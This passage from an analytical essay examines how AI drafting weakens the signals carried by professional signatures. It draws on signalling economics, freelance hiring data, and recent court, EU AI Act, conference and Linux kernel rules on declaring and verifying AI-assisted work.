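AI can shorten the file for a sound design without making the seal less informative, as long as the file for an unsound design still takes more than three hours. If AI cut the file to ten minutes for a sound design and an hour for an unsound one, the unsound one would still take six times as long, but the engineer would sign both because an hour is less than three. If AI cut the time to five minutes for a sound design but only to four hours for an unsound one, readers would learn as much from the seal as before, and the engineer would waste less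 time.

### Costs before signing and penalties afterwards

The file is a cost that the engineer pays before signing, whatever happens to the building. Lawsuits, fines and lost clients come later, and mostly if the work proves bad. Adding both kinds of cost to Spence's condition gives

effort + expected penalty for sound work < value of the signature < effort + expected penalty for unsound work

At $100 an hour, the seal in the example is worth $300. As before, one serious error in ten leads to a $50,000 claim, so the expected penalty for an unsound design is $5,000, if the engineer can pay.

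| Cost to the engineer of signing one design | Sound design | Unsound design |
|---|---|---|
| Effort before AI | $100 | $600 |
| Effort with AI | $8 | $8 |
| Expected penalty, if the engineer knows which design is which | $0 | $5,000 |
| Expected penalty as the engineer sees it, if they can't tell | $250 | $250 |

With AI, an engineer still loses about $4,700 by sealing a design they know is unsound. This penalty still separates good work from bad, although effort no longer does. It would stop doing so if the chance that an error leads to a claim fell below about 1 in 170.

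A signature can still be informative when signing takes almost no time or money, provided that later penalties deter people from signing bad work. Penalties may fail to do this because nobody discovers the errors, because the signer has no money or reputation to lose, or because the signer doesn't know which work is bad.

AI drafting makes an engineer less likely to know whether a particular design is sound. An engineer who hasn't read a draft knows only that 5 per cent of drafts are unsound, and so expects a penalty of $250 on each. That is less than the seal is worth, so the engineer signs them all. If 10 per cent were unsound, the expected penalty would be $500 and the engineer would sign none. Either way, the seal does not distinguish sound designs from unsound ones.

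An hour's check would restore much of the difference. It costs $100 and cuts the expected penalty from $250 to $25, so the engineer earns $167 on a checked design and $42 on an unread one. An engineer with time to spare would check, but one short of time would earn more by sealing unread designs in bulk, since each takes only five minutes.

Assembling the file by hand could also help the engineer discover problems with the design. If the calculations still disagreed after two hours, even an engineer who began with no opinion about the design had reason to suspect it was unsound. When AI does this work, it removes effort that discouraged bad signatures and one of the ways signers learned that they had reason to fear signing.

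### Why people pay for an empty certificate

A signature can remain in demand even when it gives readers almost no information. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) models a certifier that learns the quality of sellers' goods and chooses what to reveal to buyers. Lizzeri proves that, in a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. The certifier can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

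Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, derive the mechanism again in a simple form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every owner in a town has to sell. The houses are worth anything from nothing to $400,000, with an average of $200,000, and owners know what their own houses are worth but buyers don't. The town's only certifier sells a blank certificate for just under $200,000. Buyers assume that a house without one is worthless, and pay $200,000 for a house with one. Every owner therefore buys the certificate, even if their house is worthless, because it leaves them slightly better off than selling without it. No house goes on sale without a certificate, so buyers never see evidence against their assumption. Nearly all the money goes to the certifier, and buyers know no more about any certified house than before.

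The theorem assumes a single certifier, and Lizzeri also shows that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. It also assumes that sellers know the quality of their goods from the beginning, which Asseyer and Weksler (2022) point out in *Certification Design with Common Values* when they compare the result with later work. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that when sellers can choose the quality of their products, a certifier does improve buyers' information and gives sellers more reason to produce good work, although quality stays lower than it would be if buyers could see it directly.

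Engineers usually compete, so the theorem doesn't predict that their seals convey no information. But it shows that strong demand for seals doesn't prove that they inform anyone. Where the law requires a seal, or lenders distrust unsealed plans, clients will pay for one regardless of what the engineer did before applying it.

A more recent model by Celik and Strausz suggests that a certifier is likely to leave out information that only a new test would reveal. They prove that a monopoly certifier maximises profit by getting sellers to reveal everything they already know while restricting new test results. In their main example, the certifier runs no informative tests. It sells the same blank certificate at many prices, and sellers reveal how confident they are in their product by the price they publicly choose to pay. If a product known to be of high quality is worth 1, this earns the certifier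 an average of 1/3 per seller, compared with 1/4 from a single price.

This is discouraging for AI drafts, because a client who has just received one usually has little private knowledge to reveal. Somebody has to test the calculations, and the monopolist in this model undersupplies test results.

Noise doesn't necessarily drive a certifier out of business either. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) models a certifier that can charge more for a noisier rating, which more firms may also adopt. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, sellers don't know the quality of their goods at first, and a very precise certificate leads the certifier to set a fee at which only some of them buy. If the certificate is cruder and the fee lower, all sellers may buy, which can leave the market better informed overall. The three-minute engineer could make a similar defence, having removed 100 serious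 errors in a year while the one-hour engineer removed 45. But the engineer's readers, unlike the buyers in the model, don't know how crude the check behind the signature is.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

The best measurements of a signal losing its value come from job applications. Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) uses records from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid for them. It covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs that were posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and had budgets of $30 to $250. Each application contained a price and a short written proposal.

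The researchers used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. The model answered nine questions, such as whether the applicant had understood the task and avoided stock phrases, and the scores ran from 0 to 18. Answers about tailoring counted double, and proposals copied almost word for word from the applicant's earlier ones got no credit for tailoring. For most applicants, the website also recorded the time between opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, this time averaged about a minute and a half.

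Even such a small effort was informative. A given freelancer's proposals were more closely tailored when they took longer to write, and freelancers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could see only the proposal, not the time spent on it. Among freelancers who were hired, each extra point on the scale was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of a five-star result.

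In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes proposals with one click. Proposals from the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a markedly better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None |

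(A "markedly better" proposal is one standard deviation above another, a measure of the typical spread in scores.)

Proposals' scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer predicted much about how the job would go. Time spent on a proposal still predicted a good result almost as strongly as it had earlier. However, among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer had lower scores, so employers could no longer use the scores to recognize effort.

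These are measurements, but they have the usual limits of a comparison over time. The number of applications per job roughly doubled, which could also have changed how employers read them, and the researchers saw results only for people who were hired. The timing supports their explanation, because scores rose sharply in the month the tool appeared, even when the researchers compared each freelancer's proposals only with that person's earlier ones.

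The paper's most quoted figures come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market before ChatGPT from the data, then removed written proposals as a source of information while keeping everything else the same. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, and average wages fell by 5 per cent. Employers ended up no worse off because they paid less for the weaker freelancers they hired, but a lower engineering fee would not compensate a family living under a weak roof.

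A written proposal is also an easier signal to destroy than a professional signature, because nearly all it demands of a freelancer is the effort of preparing it. A freelancer who sends a well-tailored proposal and then does poor work may get a bad rating but won't lose a licence. The study therefore shows what happens when AI removes the effort and little else makes the proposal credible. Proposals most closely resemble professional sign-off in that readers can't see how much effort went into them. An hour's check and a three-minute check lead to the same seal, much as careful and hurried applicants can now send equally impressive proposals.

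### When readers ask for more

Readers who notice that a signal has become easier to produce can demand more of it. Suppose that careful firms take 30 minutes to write each page of supporting analysis, careless firms take 60, and a reader's trust is worth three hours of work to either. If a reader insists on three pages, only careful firms will write them, and each will spend an hour and a half. If AI cuts the time to 8 minutes a page for careful firms and 10 for careless ones, the reader has to insist on 18 pages to keep the careless firms out. Careful firms then spend 2 hours and 24 minutes, more than before even though each page takes less time, and the reader learns the same amount.

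Vaccari proves a general result of this kind in a model where companies sell AI assistance to applicants who want to look able. Profitable assistance can leave society worse off even if employers still identify every applicant correctly, because easier imitation forces the able to produce more. (The calculation counts only the resources spent on signalling and the accuracy of the assessments. It gives the extra pages no value of their own.)

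The signal can also fail outright. Less able applicants save more effort by using AI, so they may start paying for it at a level of quality where able applicants still work by hand. Over that range, improving an application takes less effort for the less able applicant than for the able one. An able applicant would then have to produce something much better to stand out, and may decide that it isn't worth it. Both groups then send the same application, and employers can't use it to tell them apart. In other cases, only some of the less able applicants send that application, and the rest send a basic one, which shows employers that they are less able.

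Vaccari's applicants can also offer evidence that is harder to produce with AI, such as a supervised work trial. If there is enough of this evidence to make imitation not worthwhile, employers can tell the two groups apart whatever the AI companies do. The equivalent for an engineer might be half an hour of live questions about how the loads reach the foundations. A careful engineer could answer at once, while a hasty one would have to study the report first.

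Smaller increases in verification can leave employers knowing less about applicants than before. When able applicants can prove more in a supervised trial, they buy less AI assistance. The company selling it may then earn more by changing its prices to suit less able applicants, who use the assistance to look as able as the others. Vaccari proves all these results for a market with two levels of ability, but doesn't estimate how often real markets meet the conditions.

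### When endorsement rewards substance

Readers of scientific journals rely on an editor's endorsement much as homeowners rely on an engineer's. In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, Martin Bichler and Ram Gopal compare a journal with a website that runs the same automated checks on papers but has no human reviewers to endorse them. Authors divide their effort between substance and presentation. They value the journal's endorsement, so they will work harder at whatever its reviewers reward.

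The main theorem gives the condition under which the journal leads authors to do more substantive work than the website does. In its simplest form, the condition is

reward for presentation ÷ reward for substance < cost of presentation ÷ competition for the author's time

The last term measures how much time spent on presentation interferes with substantive work. When AI reduces the effort presentation takes and the last term stays the same, the right-hand side shrinks. Reviewers who are slightly too impressed by good writing can do more harm once every author can produce it than they did when it took a lot of effort.

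Bichler and Gopal show that reviewers who try to predict substance as well as they can may rely more on presentation when it becomes easier to produce. Able authors produce more of both, so good presentation remains a clue to good work, and the best weight to give it relative to the reviewers' own reading of the substance can rise. In one numerical example, reducing the effort needed for a given level of presentation by a fifth raises this weight from 0.28 to 0.46, while the tolerable limit falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The journal's authors go from doing about 6 per cent more substantive work than the website's to doing about 2 per cent less.

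Such a reversal is possible but not typical, since it requires presentation to take far less effort than substance. The effect on substantive work also disappears if AI makes presentation so easy that it takes no time from other work.

The paper's data don't test the theorem. Bichler and Gopal analysed 150,634 reviews from a large machine-learning conference, whose reviewers score each paper separately for soundness, presentation and contribution. In 2024 and 2025, an extra point for presentation was associated with about 40 per cent as large a rise in the overall rating as an extra point for contribution. Presentation may have influenced the ratings, or clear writing may have helped reviewers see a paper's strengths. Reviewers who liked a paper may also have scored it higher on everything.

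They also cite a small trial that bears more directly on catching errors. Referees who read only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions. A corrected draft was therefore only 1.2 times as likely to pass as a flawed one. The invented three-minute check does about as badly, with a ratio of 1.1.

In the model, an endorsement is a judgement that a paper is original and significant, while automated checks cover correctness. An engineer who seals a report, by contrast, is mostly vouching that it is correct. The theorem is therefore reason for concern about engineers who approve reports because they read well, but it has little bearing on those who recalculate the beams.

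### How a certificate can lose its credibility suddenly

A second theorem in *Certification under Cheap Generation* concerns the journal's credibility, defined as the share of endorsed papers that are genuine contributions. Good authors submit only if the journal's endorsement is credible enough to justify the wait, and it is credible only if they submit. Papers that take little effort to produce make the wait longer, and those that the journal endorses by mistake lower its credibility. Some good authors then stop submitting, which lowers it further.

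In a numerical example, reviewers endorse worthless papers as readily as genuine ones. The figures below are relative to the number of genuine papers that authors could submit.

| Worthless papers reaching reviewers | Genuine papers submitted | Genuine share of endorsed papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 91% |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 65% |
| 0.68 | 0.29 | 30% |
| Slightly more | 0 | 0% |

The decline is gradual until the flow of worthless papers reaches about 0.68. Beyond that point, no level of genuine submissions above zero is sustainable, and the remaining good authors all leave. Removing the worthless papers afterwards wouldn't automatically bring those authors back, since each would still see a journal that no other good authors submit to.

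The theorem doesn't imply that journals will collapse. In another example, the flow of worthless papers rises but levels off below 0.2, and the journal survives. If reviewers never endorse a worthless paper, the trap disappears and the journal faces only delays. Catching errors before endorsement is therefore more valuable than the errors alone suggest, because it also keeps good authors from leaving.

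Professional seals could follow a similar path, but more slowly or less visibly. An author who distrusts a journal can post the paper online instead, whereas a builder who distrusts seals may still need one to get a permit. A discredited seal might therefore stay as common as ever, like the blank certificate, while lenders and insurers hired their own engineers. Signed reports are also much more reliable to begin with. Even if the invented engineer read nothing, 95 per cent of them would be sound, compared with the 30 per cent at which the example journal reaches its tipping point. But an unsound roof can kill people, while a worthless paper mostly wastes readers' time, so readers may give up on seals long before the error rate looks high by a journal's standards.

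Careful engineers could be the ones who leave the market. If clients stop paying more for a seal because they can't tell how carefully the engineer checked the report, an engineer who spends an hour on each report can no longer cover the cost of that hour.

### When nobody can afford to verify

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the argument from single certificates to the whole economy. It compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. More computing power keeps lowering the first cost, but human time and experience limit how far the second can fall. As this gap widens, AI can do a growing amount of work that people can't afford to check. A structural report takes an hour to check, but people can judge chat, images and short pieces of code in seconds, which the paper gives as one reason the first widely used AI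 products produced them.

The paper argues that using unverified work then becomes "privately rational", because whoever skips the check keeps the savings while other people bear part of the risk. For the invented engineer, for example, skipping an hour's check saves $100 and adds $225 to the expected claims on a report, so an engineer who pays every claim in full does better to check. If claimants can collect only a fifth of what they are owed, skipping the check adds $45 to the engineer's expected costs, and the people in the buildings bear the other $180.

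Catalini and colleagues also expect verification to become scarcer. Senior professionals learned to spot errors by doing routine work as juniors, and AI is taking over that work. The researchers warn against filling the gap with AI checkers that have the same blind spots as the AI they check.

Catalini and colleagues predict that as work gets cheaper to produce, more of the profit will go to those who can verify it and to those who will accept liability for it. They call the second business "Liability-as-a-Service", in which a company sells a promise to pay if AI work fails. They make a plausible case that somebody will want to buy such a promise, but their prediction comes from a theoretical model, and they don't measure whether the market is moving that way.

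Underwriting could restore the signal that is lost when signing becomes cheap. The engineer pays the premium before signing, so it discourages careless signatures even from someone with no assets to lose in a lawsuit. An underwriter that audited a sample of each engineer's reports could match premiums to expected claims, charging the careful engineer about $25 a report and the hasty one about $225. Readers could then learn a good deal from the premium alone.

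An underwriter that didn't audit the two engineers in the invented town would have to charge them the same rate. It would need about $215 a report to break even, because the hasty engineer signs twenty times as many reports as the careful one. The careful engineer would then pay more than eight times the cost of their own mistakes, and would have the stronger reason to stop signing.

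## How institutions now define what a signature says

A court or a publisher can make a rule about what people must declare when they sign, whereas an underwriter has to audit engineers to tell a careful one from a hasty one. Several institutions have recently written or proposed such rules for work that AI helped to produce. The rules differ mainly because the institutions use signatures for different purposes.

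### Lawyers' names on legal arguments

The Civil Justice Council, which keeps the civil courts of England and Wales under review, asked a working group whether new rules on court documents were needed because of AI. The group published its first proposals in February 2026 in an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, the final report, published on 29 October, makes 15 recommendations, which are not binding until the committee that writes the court rules adopts them.

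| Document | What the court wants from it | Recommended declaration about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pleading or skeleton argument | A party's case, with a lawyer answerable for it | None |
| Statement by a witness of fact | What the witness remembers, in their own words | AI did not generate or influence the substance |
| Expert report | An opinion that the other side can test | How AI generated or influenced the substance, if it did |

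A pleading sets out a party's claims or defence, and a skeleton argument outlines its legal case for the judge. The judge can read the cases cited, and the opposing lawyer has a strong interest in finding mistakes, so the judge doesn't rely on a lawyer's signature to decide whether a legal argument is right. The signature mainly establishes liability, because what the court mainly needs is somebody it can penalise if the document is misleading.

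The Civil Justice Council gave several reasons in the interim report for not also requiring a declaration. AI is becoming so common in legal software that lawyers may soon struggle to say when they have used it. A rule would also have to separate uses worth declaring from trivial ones such as spell-checking, and declarations could prompt further questions and delay cases. Naming the AI tool might suggest that the tool, not the lawyer, was responsible for the content, which would invite the excuse that "the machine said so".

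Garfield Law, a law firm in England, already uses an AI platform to produce simple pleadings. Its regulator required it to designate solicitors who remain accountable for meeting professional standards. Most respondents to the consultation seem to have been content with this approach. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* describes a strong consensus that lawyers' existing duties are sufficient for pleadings and legal arguments.

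The main objection to the council's approach is that a judge can't tell from the name on a skeleton argument how many of its cases the lawyer checked. The solicitor in *Ayinde* who cited 18 fictitious authorities had put his name to them. The approach therefore depends on penalties to make lawyers check, and the evidence that penalties do this is weak.

The rule also depends on other people to catch what the lawyer missed. That is reasonable in a lawsuit, although opponents and judges sometimes miss fake cases too, and checking takes their time. The family under the engineer's roof has no opposing engineer to check the work, so a rule that works tolerably well for legal arguments could work badly for structural reports.

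### Witnesses and their own words

Readers can check a legal argument without knowing who wrote it, but usually only the witness knows what the witness remembers. Suppose a witness thinks a van was "going a bit fast", and an AI system changes this to "travelling at excessive speed". The witness might find nothing wrong with the new sentence and sign the statement, and the judge would lose a clue to how sure the witness was. An engineer who checks an AI draft for an hour can make it as good as their own work, but a witness's approval doesn't restore the wording that the AI system replaced.

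The court rules already require witness statements to be in the witness's own words where practicable. In the interim report, the council proposed that the lawyer involved in preparing a statement for trial should declare that nobody had used AI to generate its content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence.

The final report has the witness make the declaration, since the witness is more likely to know whether they pasted a draft into ChatGPT at home. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) quotes the new wording, in which the witness declares that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the statement's "substantive content". The working group said it was concerned with the result, not with the use of AI or the choice of tool. Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil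 proceedings* (2026) explains that the declaration would not rule out any particular tool. A witness could still dictate a statement to transcription software.

The word "influenced" is hard to apply. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers worry it could cover even routine preparation and research. A witness who asks a chatbot when a road closed, and then remembers the day differently, may not notice the influence.

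A criminal case from June 2026 shows that AI can affect evidence without writing any of it. In *R v FGD*, which Reed Smith describes, a complainant's phone contained AI-generated mock cross-examination questions with suggested answers. The Court of Appeal held that this was coaching, which the law forbids whether a person or a machine does it. The court also recommended that witnesses' use of AI in criminal cases be examined, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI*.

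Enforcement is another problem. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* expresses doubt that either software or people can reliably identify whether someone used AI on a legal document, and warns that the parties could end up in side disputes about it. The article also presents a case for allowing more help, since AI could help people with learning difficulties or little education express themselves more clearly. Lawyers, after all, have long drafted statements for their clients. But under the stricter rules of the business courts, a lawyer who does this must work from a record of what the witness told them and may not go beyond it.

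### Godwin v Godwin

In April 2026, before any such declaration existed, a High Court judge in Leeds had to deal with AI-assisted statements. Two brothers, neither of whom had a lawyer, were in dispute over their father's burial (Mishcon de Reya, *Godwin v Godwin*, 2026).

The defendant and his former wife each disclosed in their statements that a "digital assistant", which turned out to be ChatGPT, had given them limited help with grammar, spelling and presentation. They said that they had written the first drafts themselves and that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words. Doughty Street Chambers quotes the judgment at length.

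The judge was not persuaded. Both witnesses could have used the spell-checker in their word processors. People don't ordinarily call an AI tool "a digital assistant" in conversation, so the phrase might have come from ChatGPT, or the defendant might have been trying to obscure what he had used. Neither witness had given the court a first draft. The judge could not be sure that the statements were in their own words, and treated both witnesses' evidence cautiously. The court ordered that the father be buried in England.

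The judge found only that the court couldn't rule out that ChatGPT had changed the evidence. The first drafts would have helped far more than a better-worded declaration, because anyone could have compared them with the final versions. The council had noted a similar problem in its interim report, saying that AI-assisted statements could mislead unless lawyers had to keep notes or recordings of their witness interviews.

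*Godwin* may also discourage witnesses from disclosing that they used AI. These two disclosed some use, though vaguely, and the court gave their evidence less weight, while a witness who says nothing might escape notice. According to the law firm CMS, the case and the consultation led regulatory bodies to conclude that nobody should use AI to produce witness statements until further guidance appears. A ban is clearer than a rule about "influence", but no easier to enforce.

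### Experts who have to show their reasoning

An expert witness may give opinions, and the court needs to know how the expert reached them. The interim report accepted that expert evidence may include material from AI if the expert identifies and explains it. It cited a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, 20 per cent of whom said they had used AI in that role, and *Kohls v Ellison*, a Minnesota case in which an expert used AI to draft a report and accidentally submitted false information.

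Under the final recommendations, experts would declare any AI that generated or influenced the substance of their reports, in enough detail for opponents and the court to test the evidence. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports a speech to expert witnesses by Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a co-chair of the working group. She expected the declaration to cover the expert's methodology and why AI was appropriate for the task. Experts would have to name the tool only in exceptional cases, although the interim report had proposed that they always name it.

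Smith told experts not to wait for the rule, saying they could otherwise face searching questions about AI in cross-examination. She said the main risk was "the erosion of independent judgment". So also describes *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), in which an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to produce a parenting assessment and assessments of relatives who might care for a child. The judge could not give the social worker's evidence much weight after finding that AI had influenced a significant part of it.

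Of the English proposals, this one is the closest to what readers want from an engineer. When giving evidence, the hypothetical engineer who spent an hour on the work could disclose the AI draft and then explain why the beams were adequate. The engineer who spent three minutes could also disclose it, but a barrister would need only a few questions to discover how little checking they had done.

But most signed reports never reach a courtroom, and the declaration mainly concerns what the AI did. An expert who agreed with a draft after a quick look could describe the software accurately without revealing how long they spent reading its output, and might sincerely believe the conclusion was their own. The recommendation works best where someone has the time and motive to ask further questions.

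### When a translator signs

Translators are hard to place in these categories. When a party files a witness statement in a foreign language, the translator must sign the original and certify that the translation is accurate. In the interim report, the Civil Justice Council asked whether the court needs to inquire further when a translator has used AI but is willing to sign and take responsibility.

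There is a good case for leaving the matter there. The translator doesn't rely on memory, and a competent one can compare the AI's version with the original line by line, so the origin of the words matters much less than it does for the witness. But a judge who can't read the original can't tell from the certificate whether the translator compared every line or skimmed a page.

The council also suggested letting parties use publicly available machine translation without a human translator, as long as they named the tool and other parties could check the result with such a tool. The ability to repeat the translation would replace the translator's signature, although running the same tool again would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

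*AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) discusses an immigration tribunal case about how much weight to give a witness letter that ChatGPT had translated, and about checking documents before filing them.

### Declaring AI use and declaring a check

Some American courts have gone further than the English council with lawyers' own documents. The Civil Justice Council quotes a 2024 rule of the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, which requires a notice on the first page of any brief that a lawyer prepared with generative AI. The judge can also order the lawyer to identify the parts that AI helped to write. In the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga issued a more demanding order in May 2025. It applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves, who must

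1. disclose that they used generative AI
2. identify the passages that contain its output
3. name the tool and explain how they used it
4. certify that they have verified every citation to the law or the record.

In New South Wales, affidavits and witness statements must state that AI did not generate their content, much as the English council recommends. Authors who use AI for written submissions must instead verify that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case.

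The Texas notice alerts judges to documents that deserve a closer look. This was useful when few lawyers used AI and those who did often cited invented cases. If nearly every brief carries the notice, though, it no longer helps a judge decide which ones to check. Lawyers may also leave the notice out if they expect judges to mistrust any brief that includes it.

Verification statements last longer because they describe what the lawyer did. The invented engineers illustrate the difference if we assume that an hour is long enough to recalculate every main beam in a report and three minutes is not.

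| Statement on the report | One-hour engineer | Three-minute engineer |
|---|---|---|
| "AI drafted this report" | True | True |
| "I take full responsibility for this report" | True | True |
| "I recalculated every main beam" | True | False |
| "I spent this long checking" | 60 minutes | 3 minutes |

Both engineers could truthfully make the first two statements, so only the other two would help a reader distinguish a 0.5 per cent risk of serious error from a 4.5 per cent risk. A signer can also attest to the review process instead of the content, for instance by stating that each report in a batch was checked for an hour.

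An explicit statement also makes carelessness riskier for the signer. Rule 11 already requires American lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign, but people can argue about what is reasonable. A lawyer who certifies that they verified all 27 citations in a brief, when they verified none, has made a plainly false statement to the court.

Such statements can still become boilerplate if a lawyer pastes the same certificate into every brief or the drafting system adds it automatically. The certificate would then take no effort, and would deter carelessness only if courts sometimes asked for proof. Arteaga's certificate also covers only the citations, so it gives a judge no assurance about the argument that connects them.

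### European publishers and the missing label

The European Union's AI Act gives some publishers a choice between a disclosure and a check. Article 50(4) covers AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that someone publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest. The organisation or professional using the AI system must disclose that the text is artificial. The duty doesn't apply if the text has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. (There is a separate exception for some uses in criminal investigations.)

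The exemption requires both a review and someone with editorial responsibility. A newspaper whose software posts articles without human control has to label them, even if its editor promises to take responsibility for every word. A website where nobody holds editorial responsibility can't rely on the exemption for an AI article, even if a freelancer has checked it carefully.

There are good reasons for this arrangement. Readers of a news article mostly want to know whether it is accurate and whom to blame if it isn't, and an editor can help with both, whatever software produced the first draft. If every article written with any help from AI carried a label, readers would soon learn to ignore the labels. Labels might also lead readers to distrust good, carefully edited articles.

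The article does not specify how thorough the review must be. Suppose a city publishes the invented engineer's reports to inform residents about the safety of public buildings, and takes editorial responsibility for them. If nobody reads the AI drafts, the city has to label them, and residents face a 5 per cent risk of a serious error in each. If a three-minute look counts as review, the city can remove the label although the risk is still 4.5 per cent. Residents who would have been cautious about a labelled report might then trust it. The exemption would cover reports with a 4.5 per cent risk as well as those with a 0.5 per cent risk, but not those with a 5 per cent risk.

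A regulator or court could prevent this by reading "a process of human review" strictly, since the phrase arguably means something more organised than a glance. But readers of an unlabelled article would still have to guess whether a person wrote it, an editor checked an AI draft, or the publisher broke the rule.

Article 50(4) also allows a company to hold editorial responsibility. That gives regulators a company to pursue, which may protect readers better than holding a junior editor with no money responsible. But it puts less of the reviewer's own reputation at stake, since the article doesn't require publishers to name whoever reviewed the text. Arthur Andersen's experience with Enron suggests that having a valuable company name to protect doesn't always make individuals careful about what they approve.

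### Computer scientists who have to explain their papers

The program committee of STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The 2027 rules allow both authors and reviewers to use AI, but each author can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work.

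Making the names public puts the authors' reputations at stake before any reviewer has read the paper. The video is closer to a costly signal, since an author who doesn't understand the proof has to work harder to make one. It also suits a conference, where people hope to find ideas they can use in their own work, not only learn that a theorem is true.

Understanding a proof doesn't make it correct. An author could clearly and sincerely explain an argument with a gap in it, while a computer could verify a proof that no author understood. An author could also read out a script written by AI. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but asking them would take far more of the reviewers' time. And one author's explanation says little about what the others understand, although all their names are on the paper.

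The cap on submissions deals with mass signing more directly than the other rules do. A limit of 1,000 reports a year would stop an engineer who spends three minutes on each report from signing 20,000, and nobody would have to measure how carefully the engineer checked them. The cap would remove most of the profit from hurrying, though it wouldn't force the engineer to spend an hour on each report.

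A cap on each author's submissions may give authors more time for each paper, but it doesn't limit the total number of submissions. The conference publicly listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two editions. If reviewers had the same number of hours as before, each paper would get a little under half as much of their time.

### Who signs off code for the Linux kernel

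The thousands of programmers who contribute to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add a line to each change that reads "Signed-off-by", followed by their name. The line refers to a short text called the Developer Certificate of Origin. By signing, contributors certify, broadly, that they have the right to submit the code under the project's open-source licence, not that the code works.

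A "Reviewed-by" line means that the named person has reviewed the change on technical grounds and believes it is sound, but doesn't guarantee it. A "Tested-by" line means that the person has successfully tested the change in some environment. A single change can carry different names on each line, so readers can tell which of these a signature covers.

The project's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids AI agents from adding "Signed-off-by", on the grounds that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human who submits the code has to review everything the AI generated, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. The guidance also introduces an "Assisted-by" line, which names the AI tool and model version.

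The English council worried that naming a tool might shift responsibility onto it. The kernel's guidance avoids this by putting the tool's name on one line and the responsible human's on another. Recording the tool is useful even if the person who used it is fully answerable, because if a model turns out to make a characteristic mistake, developers can search for the changes it assisted and review them.

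The sign-off is harder to justify for AI code than for code a person wrote. Programmers usually know where their own work came from, but nobody may be able to trace how a model's code depends on the programs in its training data, some of which may have incompatible licences. The contributor can accept responsibility for that risk, but may have little evidence that the code is free of it. Searching for close matches with existing programs would reduce the risk without removing it.

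"Assisted-by" also doesn't show how carefully the contributor reviewed the code. A programmer who studied every line would add the same two lines as one who only saw that the program ran. A contributor who left out "Assisted-by" might never be found out. The maintainers, who decide what goes into the kernel, know whom to ask when something breaks, but before they accept a change they still have to read the code themselves or find a reviewer whose name they trust.
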